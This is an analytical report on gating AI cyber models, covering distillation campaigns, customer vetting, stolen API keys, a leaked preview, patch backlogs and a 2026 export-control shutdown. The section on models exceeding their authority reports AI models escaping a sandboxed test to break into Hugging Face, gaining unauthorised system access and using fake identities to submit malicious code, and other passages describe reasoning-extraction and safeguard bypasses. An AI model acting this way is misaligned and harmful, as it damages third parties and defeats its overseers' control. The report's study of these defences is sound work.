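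Some exchanges may also not have been used as training examples. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' work. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Other companies used Claude to grade answers or clean up data. The counts therefore measure how heavily the companies used Claude, not how much their models learned from it.

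Outputs can also reach a distiller indirectly. Of the other two developers, Anthropic says that SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and that MiniMax set up a shell company to resell access to American models, apparently to collect the conversations.

On 8 September the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made similar accusations in a joint advisory against six Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) notes that the agencies described the state's role carefully, saying the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness".

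### What the accused say, and what remains unproven

None of the six companies responded to The Next Web's requests for comment. The Chinese foreign ministry called the advisory's claims unfounded accusations and smears (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*).

After the June accusation against Alibaba, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted Tian Feng, who described distillation as widely used in the industry. That is true, but it doesn't address the alleged fake accounts. Tian is a former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later.

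The best-known dispute concerns Moonshot's Kimi K3. In July, White House official Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's strongest public model (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers replied that there was no evidence for the claim, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

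CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies repeated the allegation in their advisory, listing Fable 5 among 18 American models that they said Moonshot had distilled for Kimi K2 and K3. But when Anthropic described Moonshot's campaign the same month, it did not mention Fable and said that the vast majority of the forwarded requests went to Opus models. Both accounts can be true if Moonshot used Fable only lightly. Moonshot also had little time to use Fable for K3, because Fable had been public for only about six weeks when Kratsios made the accusation, and was unavailable for part of that time.

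People disagree even more about how much distillation matters. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. AsiaOne reports that two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disputed this, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Settling the argument would require comparing a model trained with the copied data to one trained without it, rather than counting exchanges, and only the accused companies could make that comparison.

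### Z.AI's attempt to copy cyber skill

Anthropic's September report contains one distillation case that involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. This was almost certainly Z.AI's, because the report describes no other attempt on Fable and Anthropic saw none on Mythos. According to Anthropic, Z.AI set out to collect examples of offensive cyber skill from leading American models before releasing GLM-5.3. It tried Fable first, but Fable's cyber safeguards reduced the value of what it got. Z.AI eventually switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, which its employees judged to have weaker safeguards.

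This was a partial success for Anthropic. The classifiers around Fable kept Z.AI from copying Fable's skill, even though Z.AI had access to the model. But Z.AI then found another model to train on, much as an attacker turns to a different model after a refusal. When several companies' models share a skill, it is only as well protected as the weakest safeguards among them allow.

GLM-5.3 went on to write working exploits for Firefox, but the evidence doesn't establish that Z.AI succeeded in copying the skill. Z.AI used Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the other model's answers, and CAISI had already found GLM-5.2 about as good as Opus 4.6 at cyber tasks, so GLM-5.3 probably learned little from Opus 4.6. It may have learned more from the other model, but Anthropic does not name that model or estimate its effect. Z.AI's own training could also account for much of the improvement.

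No one is publicly known to have copied offensive cyber skill from a gated model. The nearest case is an attempt to copy general models that anyone could buy, and it doesn't show how much the student model gained. So the fourth premise has held so far for direct copying from a specialist model. It is much less secure for indirect learning from general models. Developers have tried this on a large scale, and it might narrow the same gap.

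### Defences and what they cost

Distillation is hard to detect because a single request can look ordinary. In Anthropic's example, a request for careful data analysis becomes suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic's classifiers therefore check for patterns across traffic as well as checking individual requests. When they flag possible distillation on Fable, Opus 4.8 responds instead, so the distiller still gets training data, but from a weaker model.

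Because distillers are rare, most of the accounts a classifier flags may belong to honest customers. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 accounts belong to distillers, and that a classifier flags 95 per cent of those and 1 per cent of the rest. It would flag 95 distillers and 999 honest customers, so about nine in ten flagged accounts would be innocent. A company that tests software with thousands of similar requests would be especially likely to be flagged by mistake.

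The harm to a customer wrongly suspected of distillation depends on how the developer responds. Fable's users see a notice when the weaker model takes over. The three US agencies suggested that developers could instead subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objects that every false alarm would leave an ordinary customer with worse answers and no way to know. For someone checking software for flaws, a secretly altered answer could be more harmful than a refusal.

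AI companies can also reveal less of a model's reasoning. Claude now summarises its reasoning, which makes the transcripts less useful for training. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic added "preserved thinking", which stops new developer accounts from editing the earlier parts of a conversation that Claude's reasoning depends on. Such edits had been a common way to expose hidden reasoning. These measures don't depend on identifying who is copying the model, but they also deprive honest developers of information that could help them understand why an answer went wrong.

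One lab sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests to find ways of extracting its hidden reasoning. Claude's safeguards stopped the vast majority, but the lab then used the few methods that worked in a larger campaign. Safeguards that block nearly every attempt can therefore still fail if an attacker can repeat the successful ones at scale.

The other main defence is to find and close the accounts. Anthropic tries to trace networks of accounts to one organisation, since banning them one at a time achieves little. When it banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second group. Anthropic also requires some suspicious users to verify their identity, which takes time and reduces privacy for honest users. These measures don't stop a company that, like SenseTime, buys saved conversations from someone else.

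Together, the defences may have begun to slow copying. The Business Times cites a person familiar with Z.AI who said that increasingly effective safeguards had partly delayed its next flagship, GLM-5.5, which the company had planned to release in November. This is one anonymous account, and the US restrictions on overseas computing power took effect the same month, so the two causes will be hard to separate. Z.AI did release GLM-5.4 in November, but built it on an existing model.

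The US government has so far done more to publicise distillation than to punish it. Commerce Department officials raised it with Chinese regulators in July. AsiaOne reports that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Distillation is not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of mid-October, the government had not put any Chinese developer on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, over distillation and had no comprehensive policy on it.

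### Recognising a copy afterwards

Penalties would be easier to justify if an outsider could tell from a model which teacher it had learned from. Shi and colleagues developed a test for this that works on open-weight students. It generates inputs on which the student is confident, sends them to each candidate teacher, and picks the teacher whose outputs agree most closely with the student's. The test doesn't require the student's training data or the teachers' weights.

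The method identified teachers much more accurately than earlier methods, but Shi and colleagues tried it only on models that classify or generate images. Language models are a harder case. The method's main version assumes that one of the candidates is the teacher, whereas the US agencies say Moonshot learned from 18 models. Two models may also answer alike because both trained on the same web pages, some of which contain text from other AI models.

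*A Public Theory of Distillation Resistance via Constraint-Coupled Reasoning Architectures* (Wei and Shu, 2026) proposes designing models so that a student can't acquire their abilities without also acquiring the internal constraints that keep them stable. The proposal is theoretical, and nobody has built such a model.

Even a reliable test would come too late to stop the skill from spreading, because it can only be run after the student's weights are published. It could still help settle disputes like the one over Kimi K3, and a developer that expected to be caught might decide not to distil.

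## Whether the gates keep the wrong users out

The fifth premise of the case for splitting is that developers approve the right people and nobody else uses the access they grant. By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both had application procedures a little like those for opening a business bank account. These are fairly good at checking who an applicant is, but much weaker at establishing what the applicant will do with the model.

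### What applicants have to show

Individual applicants to OpenAI's Daybreak programme must be at least 18, have a paid plan and pass an identity check. The trade publication Biometric Update reports that the check covers a government ID and other signals, such as the health of the applicant's device. OpenAI also requires a physical security key, a small device needed at sign-in. The account protection that comes with the key disables passwords and ordinary email recovery, so someone who breaks into a member's email can't use it to take over the AI account.

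OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* requires organisations to pass a check of the business and then OpenAI's review of their suitability. The more permissive Red tier also requires single sign-on, which lets an employer control its staff's logins in one place. Access to GPT-6 Cyber now requires separate approval on top of Red. By default, a customer's software can reach that model only from approved network addresses.

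Anthropic asks individuals for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and asks organisations for their legal name, address and registration number. Every applicant describes their security work and accepts the programme's terms. A company's own testing team must meet further requirements for offensive work. It must name its leader, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and supply evidence of skill, such as professional certificates or a redacted test report. The company must also attest that it runs background checks on its testers and controls their devices.

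A small testing firm without an industry accreditation can still qualify. It needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent client reference or similar document.

Both companies limit the work to systems that the customer owns or has permission to test, and forbid customers from passing on their access without approval. Anthropic normally retains participants' data to look for misuse. It also considers whether someone could compel an organisation to hand over its access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

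### What each check can establish

| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Photo ID and selfie | A real person matches the document | The person's intentions, and who uses the account later |
| Business registration | The company exists | Whether it does the work it describes |
| Certificates and past work | The applicant has the skills | Which side the skills will serve |
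| Legal attestation | The applicant made a promise and can be held to it | Whether the promise is true |
| Hardware security key | Whoever signs in has the key | What happens after sign-in |
| Monitoring and retained data | What the account asked the model to do | What the user did with the answer |

Proof of past security work is weaker evidence of good intentions than it seems. Anthropic's September report on misuse describes an attacker who broke into and extorted two companies, and who claimed to have also collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 from them for reporting flaws. Anthropic invites individuals who hunt for such rewards to apply for its Defense tier. In another case, a member of a Chinese-speaking espionage group had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive security role at another.

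A successful identity check can also admit the wrong person. The same report describes a Russian-speaking criminal group that tricked people into completing genuine identity checks for other online services, then took over the verified sessions.

A hardware key protects well against fake login pages because it responds only to the genuine site, but it doesn't protect a session that is already open. Anthropic found malware that collected session tokens, the data that keeps a user signed in. The malware kept collecting new tokens after victims reset their accounts.

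A stolen API key, the code that lets a customer's software send requests to a model, does less damage if it expires sooner. Anthropic's Defense tier requires customers to replace their keys at least every seven days. A thief who steals a key at a random moment in a seven-day cycle can use it for three and a half days on average. From 15 December 2026, the tier will no longer allow long-lived keys. Short lifetimes help less against an attacker who still has access to the victim's computer and can steal each replacement.

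### Stolen keys and a leaked preview

Criminals already trade in access to AI models. Anthropic describes groups whose only aim is to steal API keys and session tokens, and brokers who sell them to fraudulent resellers or other attackers. Many of the stolen keys come from customers who accidentally left them in apps or public code. One reseller advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model, while its software stole the customers' Anthropic credentials.

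An attacker can sell a stolen key or use it to get computing power at the owner's expense. The key also hides the attacker, because the activity appears to come from its owner. This is the more serious problem for a gate, since a thief who stole an approved organisation's credentials could inherit its permissions without applying. In one case, extortionists used a victim's key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic says attackers took such keys from its customers and did not compromise Anthropic's own systems.

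The Russian-speaking group that took over verified sessions also stole several providers' keys from an AI vendor, then attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. Its stated goal was to reach a pre-release Claude model. It tried more than a dozen ways to do so, and all of them failed.

This is encouraging, because the group was persistent and already had working keys to other models. But far fewer people normally have access to an unreleased model than to a specialist model that developers offer to approved customers, so the attempt is a limited test of the customer gates.

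The closest case to a confirmed breach came in April 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a small group in a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. One member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group used that person's credentials and information from another company's data breach to find the model. Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration, and Bloomberg's source said the group used the model regularly, though not for cybersecurity.

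Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems, and said it had seen no sign that the activity had spread further. It does not appear to have published a conclusion. There is therefore a credible public report of unauthorised use, but no publicly known case of an outsider using a restricted cyber model in an attack.

*A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Lindner, a security chief, who argued that if an online forum could get in, China must already have done so. That is a guess, though the incident makes it more plausible.

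Better vetting of customers would not have prevented this case, because the contractor had real credentials and was not a customer. Evaluators, vendors and cloud providers also need access to a gated model or the systems around it, and each adds people the developer has to trust.

### From dozens of organisations to thousands of users

Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to a group of large companies and about 40 other organisations. Even then, Lindner estimated that thousands of people probably had access, which made a leak almost inevitable.

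The number of users has since grown. Anthropic's Defense tier has no default limit on how many users an organisation can have, and the company aims to decide applications within two days. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page offers $1 billion in subsidised access over six months to defenders such as local governments, community banks and volunteers who maintain open-source software. These defenders badly need help, but many probably have few security staff to protect their own accounts.

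If each user has a probability p of misusing or losing control of their access in a year, the chance of at least one failure among n users is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.1 per cent, the chance of at least one failure in a year is about 10 per cent with 100 users and 63 per cent with 1,000. With 10,000 users, the developer should expect about ten failures a year. Real failures are not independent, since one break-in at a company can expose its whole team, but the risk still grows with the number of users. The developer of a large programme therefore can't rely on admitting only trustworthy people, and also has to detect failures quickly and limit what each one exposes.

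A gate that admits many users is still useful, because ten misused accounts are far fewer than there would be if anyone could sign up, and a developer can trace and close them. Anthropic also keeps its offensive tier smaller by capping each organisation's users, who must all belong to the team named in the application. If an organisation exceeds its cap, all of its workspaces lose access until its user count is back within the limit.

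Products built on these models extend access further. OpenAI's ordinary terms forbid customers to build Daybreak into anything they sell, but the company invites selected partners to build its cyber models into their security products. Anthropic was not yet reviewing applications for products in early October, but it has since begun accepting applications for defensive products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic reviews the firm and the product, but the firm chooses its customers. If the restrictions work, those customers get much less than they would from direct access to the model.

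### What a single provider can see

After approval, a developer relies mostly on monitoring, which covers only its own models. An invented example shows how much that limit matters. Suppose one job in 10,000 is an attack, and the attack has four steps. Each step also occurs in honest work but is five times as common in attacks. If the steps are independent pieces of evidence, the odds that a job is an attack after a company has seen k of them are:

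(1 ÷ 9,999) × 5ᵏ

A company that sees all four steps would estimate about a 6 per cent chance of an attack. If the attacker spreads the steps over four companies, each would estimate about 0.05 per cent, or one in 2,000. A company that investigates any job with more than a 1 per cent chance of being an attack would need to see three of the four steps, so all four companies could assess their own evidence correctly and still not investigate.

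Monitoring is harder once users have been approved, because an honest tester may spend every day looking for flaws and writing exploits, so these steps no longer distinguish an attacker from an honest user. If each step were only 1.2 times as common in attacks, seeing all four would raise the chance of an attack from 0.01 to about 0.02 per cent. The developer would have to rely on other evidence, such as a sudden change in the account's activity or a target that the customer has no permission to test, though the developer may not be able to check that permission from the conversation.

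### Looking across conversations and companies

One response is to judge an account on its whole history, so that an attacker can't hide by starting a new conversation for each step. With Astra, OpenAI made its safeguards better at using context from several conversations and broadened its monitoring of high-risk users. In the four-step example, this would let OpenAI consider together all the steps sent to its own models. OpenAI's announcement gives no figure for how many more attacks the change catches.

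This kind of monitoring depends on records, so Anthropic requires data retention. But organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos can use the programme's models for internal work without retention. Only exempt organisations can take part through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that doesn't yet support the human review of safety alerts that Anthropic normally requires. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI generally requires a separate private safety-processing system for software projects without retention.

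Developers can also place stricter limits on accounts they consider risky, as OpenAI does with Astra. This works best against people who build up a suspicious record of their own, and less well against a thief using a respected company's key, who starts with that company's good record.

Sharing information between companies addresses the visibility problem more directly. *FMF Information Sharing* describes an agreement that member firms of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed in March 2025. It covers information about weaknesses in models and their safeguards, threats such as suspected attackers, and capabilities of concern. The forum later reported that the agreement had helped it develop guidance and test data on dual-use prompts, and that it planned to try sharing information with AI companies outside the group. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic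 and Google's parent company Alphabet also announced plans in April 2026 to share information on distillation through the forum.

This still falls far short of combining the four steps in the example. A company can warn others about an attacker it has identified, but in the difficult case no company has enough evidence to issue a warning. To detect that attacker, companies would have to compare large numbers of apparently innocent requests, most of them from honest customers. That would expose customers' private work to rival AI companies. Even if companies shared every request, they would miss any steps the attacker ran on a private copy of an open-weight model.

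Frontier Model Forum (2026) also calls for clearer frameworks and protections for companies that share. The forum's published results so far are agreements and guidance, which don't show how many attacks sharing has stopped.

OpenAI is also working with other companies on a common rating system for jailbreaks, which could help them agree on which weaknesses need an urgent response. The ratings would describe failures in safeguards, so they wouldn't reveal that two ordinary-looking accounts belong to one attacker.

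### What the checks cost honest users

Applicants give up some privacy when they submit identity documents, and more when a developer keeps records of their work. Records of security work can be especially sensitive because they may describe unfixed flaws. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep these records in cloud systems they control, which would reduce the risk of exposure, but the option is not yet generally available.

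The checks also delay or block legitimate work. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton describes running into Claude's cyber safeguards and receiving approval a few days after applying. Anthropic aims to decide applications for its offensive tier within two weeks, but decisions were taking longer because of high demand. A wait of a few days may be acceptable for planned testing, but not for a company already responding to a break-in.

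Both companies warn approved users that safeguards may still stop permitted work. OpenAI says Astra's checks can pause long tasks that have no obvious connection to cybersecurity. In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, on OpenAI's user forum, a member reported losing Daybreak access without explanation a day after receiving it. Forum complaints can't show how often this happens, but a defender who builds a service around gated access has to plan for losing it.

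Stricter gates also favour established organisations. Individuals can't currently apply for the offensive tier at either company. OpenAI's more widely available Blue tier doesn't yet include Astra's advanced cyber functions, and its users still get Astra with the standard safeguards. An independent researcher, however skilled or honest, may therefore have to use a weaker model than a large company's testing team.

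### When the model exceeds its authority

Even perfect vetting of users would not stop a model from doing something its user never asked for. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI models with reduced safeguards escaped an isolated internal cyber test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. No person had directed the attack, and the models were largely looking for ways to pass the test. An internal research model was mainly responsible, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

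The problem also occurred outside OpenAI. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its test runs and found six in which models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that, in a separate UK AISI test in July, Mythos 5 used fake identities to submit malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software.

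Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. That rate can't be applied directly to customers, because their tasks and safeguards differ, but thousands of approved users could easily run that many tasks. OpenAI strongly encourages Daybreak customers to turn on an automatic review that can block dangerous actions, and advises them to run security work away from sensitive systems and the open internet. How well these precautions work depends partly on how each customer sets them up.

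## What delay gives defenders and what it costs them

An openly available model matched Mythos Preview's exploit-building ability in about five months, and some gates have probably leaked sooner. The case for splitting therefore depends heavily on its sixth premise, that the arrangement lasts long enough to matter. Whether it lasts long enough depends on how much software defenders can repair in that time and how much the restrictions hinder them.

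### The head-start argument

In *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, Anthropic explains why it gave Mythos Preview first to companies that maintain widely used software. It expected many companies to develop equally capable models soon, and said that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent their misuse. If one of them released such a model anyway, almost anyone could exploit flawed software cheaply. Early access would let the maintainers repair their software before this happened. OpenAI made a similar case when it warned of a narrowing window.

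A temporary gate can have a lasting effect because a repair outlives it. If defenders find a flaw in April and users install the fix by August, the flaw is worthless to an attacker who gets an equally capable model in September. For this to work on a large scale, three things must be true:

- Developers fix the flaws, and users install the fixes, before attackers get the capability.
- The organisations with early access cover the software that matters.
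- New flaws do not appear as fast as defenders remove old ones.

The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* calls the bet reasonable but unfalsifiable, because nobody can prove that the window closed at the right moment. That is fair for the bet as a whole, but there is evidence on each condition.

### What companies found in their own software

The best results come from companies that searched their own code. In the first month, Anthropic and about 50 Glasswing partners found more than ten thousand flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

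Firefox is close to an ideal case because Mozilla's own engineers could make the repairs without waiting for anyone else, and the browser normally updates itself. The figure of ten thousand is harder to interpret because it counts discoveries, not repairs. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an analysis in German, points out that outsiders can't see what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own products, so the public figures may greatly understate the benefit. Outsiders also have to take the companies' word for these figures, as the security expert Schneier objects in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026).

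OpenAI has published less about repairs. Besides the more than 400 kernel vulnerabilities, it reported three critical ones in a popular database and at least five in a mobile operating system. Google fixed a serious V8 flaw that OpenAI had reported. OpenAI said in August that it was still working with partners to disclose and repair the rest, and it gave no count of fixes.

Defenders also repaired many flaws without a gated model. Anthropic says that companies using its Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with Opus 4.7, a model on general sale. It attributes the speed largely to those companies fixing their own code. Gating the strongest model therefore does less harm to defenders who lack access, because they still have useful tools. Early access to that model also doesn't account for all the repairs made in 2026.

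### The backlog in open-source software

Defenders have a harder time using the delay to fix open-source software, because volunteers maintain much of it. A Claude model first flags candidate flaws. An outside security firm tries to reproduce some of them and rates their severity before the project's maintainers receive a report, but most reports reach the maintainers without that check. The maintainers then have to write and release a fix, and users have to install it.

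Anthropic publishes running totals for the process. A message on a mailing list at Openwall (2026) quotes those for May, and the dashboard that Anthropic (2026) maintains has the later ones:

| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
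| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Over these 164 days, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and fixed about three. Unpatched reports rose from 1,499 to 4,458. At the same pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if no new reports arrived.

That estimate is too pessimistic in one respect. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 had no outside check and may include false alarms. Maintainers may also decide that a real flaw isn't worth fixing, for instance because attackers can't normally reach the affected code.

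Sources disagree on the number of fixes. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217, a figure that *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) repeated to a wider audience. KIberblick attributed the difference to what each count includes. The 217 are findings marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 include every fix that maintainers have released, whether or not they replied to the report. The larger number measures repairs better, but it is still small compared with the number of reports.

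VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, also questions how dangerous the flaws were. Attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities that it credits Anthropic with finding. The low number could mean that the flaws were of little use to attackers, or that defenders used their head start to repair them before attackers found them.

Anthropic and its critics agree that people's time is now the bottleneck. Anthropic calls human review the rate-limiting step and says some maintainers asked it to send reports more slowly. For example, according to KIberblick, the lead developer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, spent hours checking five supposedly confirmed findings from Mythos and was left with one low-severity flaw. VulnCheck reports that curl later rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner, rated six as low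 severity and had yet to assess the other nine.

Checking findings more carefully before reporting them may help maintainers fix a larger share. KIberblick's publisher runs a small AI-assisted search that has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, cross-checking each one first. By the publisher's count, maintainers have fixed 80 per cent of them, compared with Anthropic's 12 per cent. But that is only about 96 repairs, and cross-checking limits how many flaws the search can report.

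### Whether the repairs fit inside the lead

Suppose defenders have a lead of L days over attackers. A flaw found on day d is harmless by the end of the lead if:

d + r + p + u ≤ L

Here r is the time to check and report the flaw, p is the time to write and release a patch, and u is the time until users have installed it. Anthropic says serious flaws found by Mythos Preview take two weeks to patch on average. Researchers in the industry usually keep an unpatched flaw secret for up to 90 days. If a patch comes sooner, they typically wait about another 45 days before publishing details, to give users time to update.

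The results below combine these figures with a lead of 150 days, roughly the five months between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. Entries marked with an asterisk are assumptions.

| Case | Report | Patch | Install | Total | Latest useful day of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company fixes its own software, which updates itself | 0* | 14 | 14* | 28 | Day 122 |
| Maintainers fix an outside report at the average speed | 14* | 14 | 45 | 73 | Day 77 |
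| Maintainers take the full 90 days | 14* | 90 | 45 | 149 | Day 1 |

A company like Mozilla can therefore use most of the lead. Volunteers who patch at the average speed can use about half of it, and those who need 90 days can protect their users only from flaws found almost as soon as the lead begins.

The middle case is probably optimistic. By 22 May, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported. If the two-week average covers only completed patches, it leaves out the slowest, which were still unfinished. The 45 days are also a convention, not a measurement of how quickly people update. Anthropic cautions on its dashboard that a released patch may not be widely installed, and some users never install one.

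Slow installation of fixes becomes more dangerous once defenders lose their lead, because attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw. GLM-5.3 developed its Firefox exploits from such fixes.

Giving defenders a longer lead would help less than speeding up patching. At the May-to-November pace, another five months would add roughly 490 open-source patches, while the backlog exceeds 4,400 reports. Doubling the patching rate would produce the same number of patches in half the time, and would still help after the gate failed.

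### Who gets the head start, and how often it must be repeated

The early users of Mythos Preview covered a lot of important software, but not all of it. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic began with 12 launch partners, all American technology or financial companies, and then added about 40 American software companies. Repairs to widely used software protect everyone who installs them, even those without access to the model, but they don't protect a hospital abroad that runs a program its own staff wrote.

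OpenAI planned broader access in April, for thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Its researcher Fouad Matin said nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. OpenAI had a commercial reason to say so, but the point about coverage is sound. Broader access also raises the risk of a leak, which would shorten the lead that all the users rely on.

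The supply of flaws shows no sign of running out. The number of open-source candidates rose by 65 per cent between May and November, partly because Anthropic searched more projects. The Firefox results are more troubling for the head-start argument. If the tenfold increase came mainly from a better model rather than a more thorough search, the previous generation had missed most of the flaws, and defenders would need a new head start with every generation of models.

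Other people also find the same flaws. VulnCheck compared Anthropic's ledger on two dates and found that duplicates rose from two in early September to more than 1,600 in November. It attributes the rise to delay, because the longer a finding sits unreported, the more likely someone else is to discover it. Some of the duplicates may come from other defenders doing useful work, but an attacker could find an unreported flaw in the same way.

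Anthropic expects developers eventually to use AI to catch flaws in their software before they release it, which would slow the arrival of new flaws. There are no figures yet to show that this has begun across the industry.

The sixth premise therefore holds best for large companies that repair their own products and can update them automatically. In much open-source software, most of the reported flaws were still unpatched when the first lead ended.

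### What refusals cost

Safeguards that slow attackers also block some legitimate work. Approved users of Daybreak Blue avoid the outer safeguards on OpenAI's general models, but a defender who has not applied or is still waiting for approval gets the restricted version.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model's classifiers have a safety margin, meaning that they also block requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that users would find the false alarms frustrating. A wide margin gives some protection against jailbreaks, since a person who gets slightly past the classifier may reach only harmless material.

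Attackers can avoid refusals by using a permissive open-weight model. Edgard Capdevielle, the head of the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that "while defenders are bound by policy, attackers are not". This somewhat overstates the difference, since some attackers give up after a refusal and approved defenders face fewer refusals. But nobody has published an estimate of how many repairs refusals have delayed or prevented, so the developers can't show that their safeguards stop more harm than they cause.

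### The June 2026 shutdown

Defenders suffered a much larger setback in June, when the US government temporarily took away both the gated model and the public one. The Commerce Department placed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls three days after Anthropic released them.

The immediate cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. They had bypassed Fable's safeguards and obtained descriptions of several software flaws and code showing how to exploit one of them. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the report on 11 June, but also said he was concerned about the cyber skills of all the leading models.

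On 12 June officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models. That evening a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required government approval before anyone abroad, or any foreign national anywhere, could use them. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone by about 10 p.m.

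Anthropic and the government describe that day differently. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government gave the company 90 minutes and no details of the threat. In *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), officials describe the controls as a last resort after hours of discussion, and White House adviser David Sacks says that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to act.

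The government had other reasons besides Amazon's report. Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of Mythos users that officials had already approved, and officials suspected one user, a South Korean telecommunications company, of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic had promptly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. Some officials also suspected that a group linked to China had used the method Amazon found, though the evidence for this is unclear.

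Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports an official's view that any model at the level of Mythos should go through the administration first, so the government could make sure its national security systems were ready. This applies the head-start argument to the government's own defences. Caution was not unreasonable, because hundreds of millions of people could use a model whose most dangerous skills were held back only by safeguards, and a respected company had just reported a way past them.

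Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow, and that withdrawing a model over such a finding would halt new releases across the industry. Its later tests support the first point. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. These results suggest that what Amazon had obtained added almost no risk. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but outside experts who saw the findings reached a similar view.

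### The researchers' letter

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. It had over 40 signatures by 14 June, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported nearly 150 two days later. The signatories included security leaders from Adobe, Zoom and Sophos.

According to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), the letter's signatories argued that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it. They noted that several other models, including Chinese ones, could do what had alarmed officials. Defense One (2026) reported that they also wanted future rules to come from a democratic process, with transparent enforcement and time for companies to fix problems.

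The argument about risk is strong on Amazon's finding, but it does not settle who should have had access to Mythos. The argument about harm to defenders is stronger for Mythos 5 than for Fable 5. Fable's safeguards already blocked so much security work that the letter described them as a source of humour among cyber experts, and the weaker Opus 4.8 remained available. So defenders without Mythos access mainly lost a better general model for writing and repairing code.

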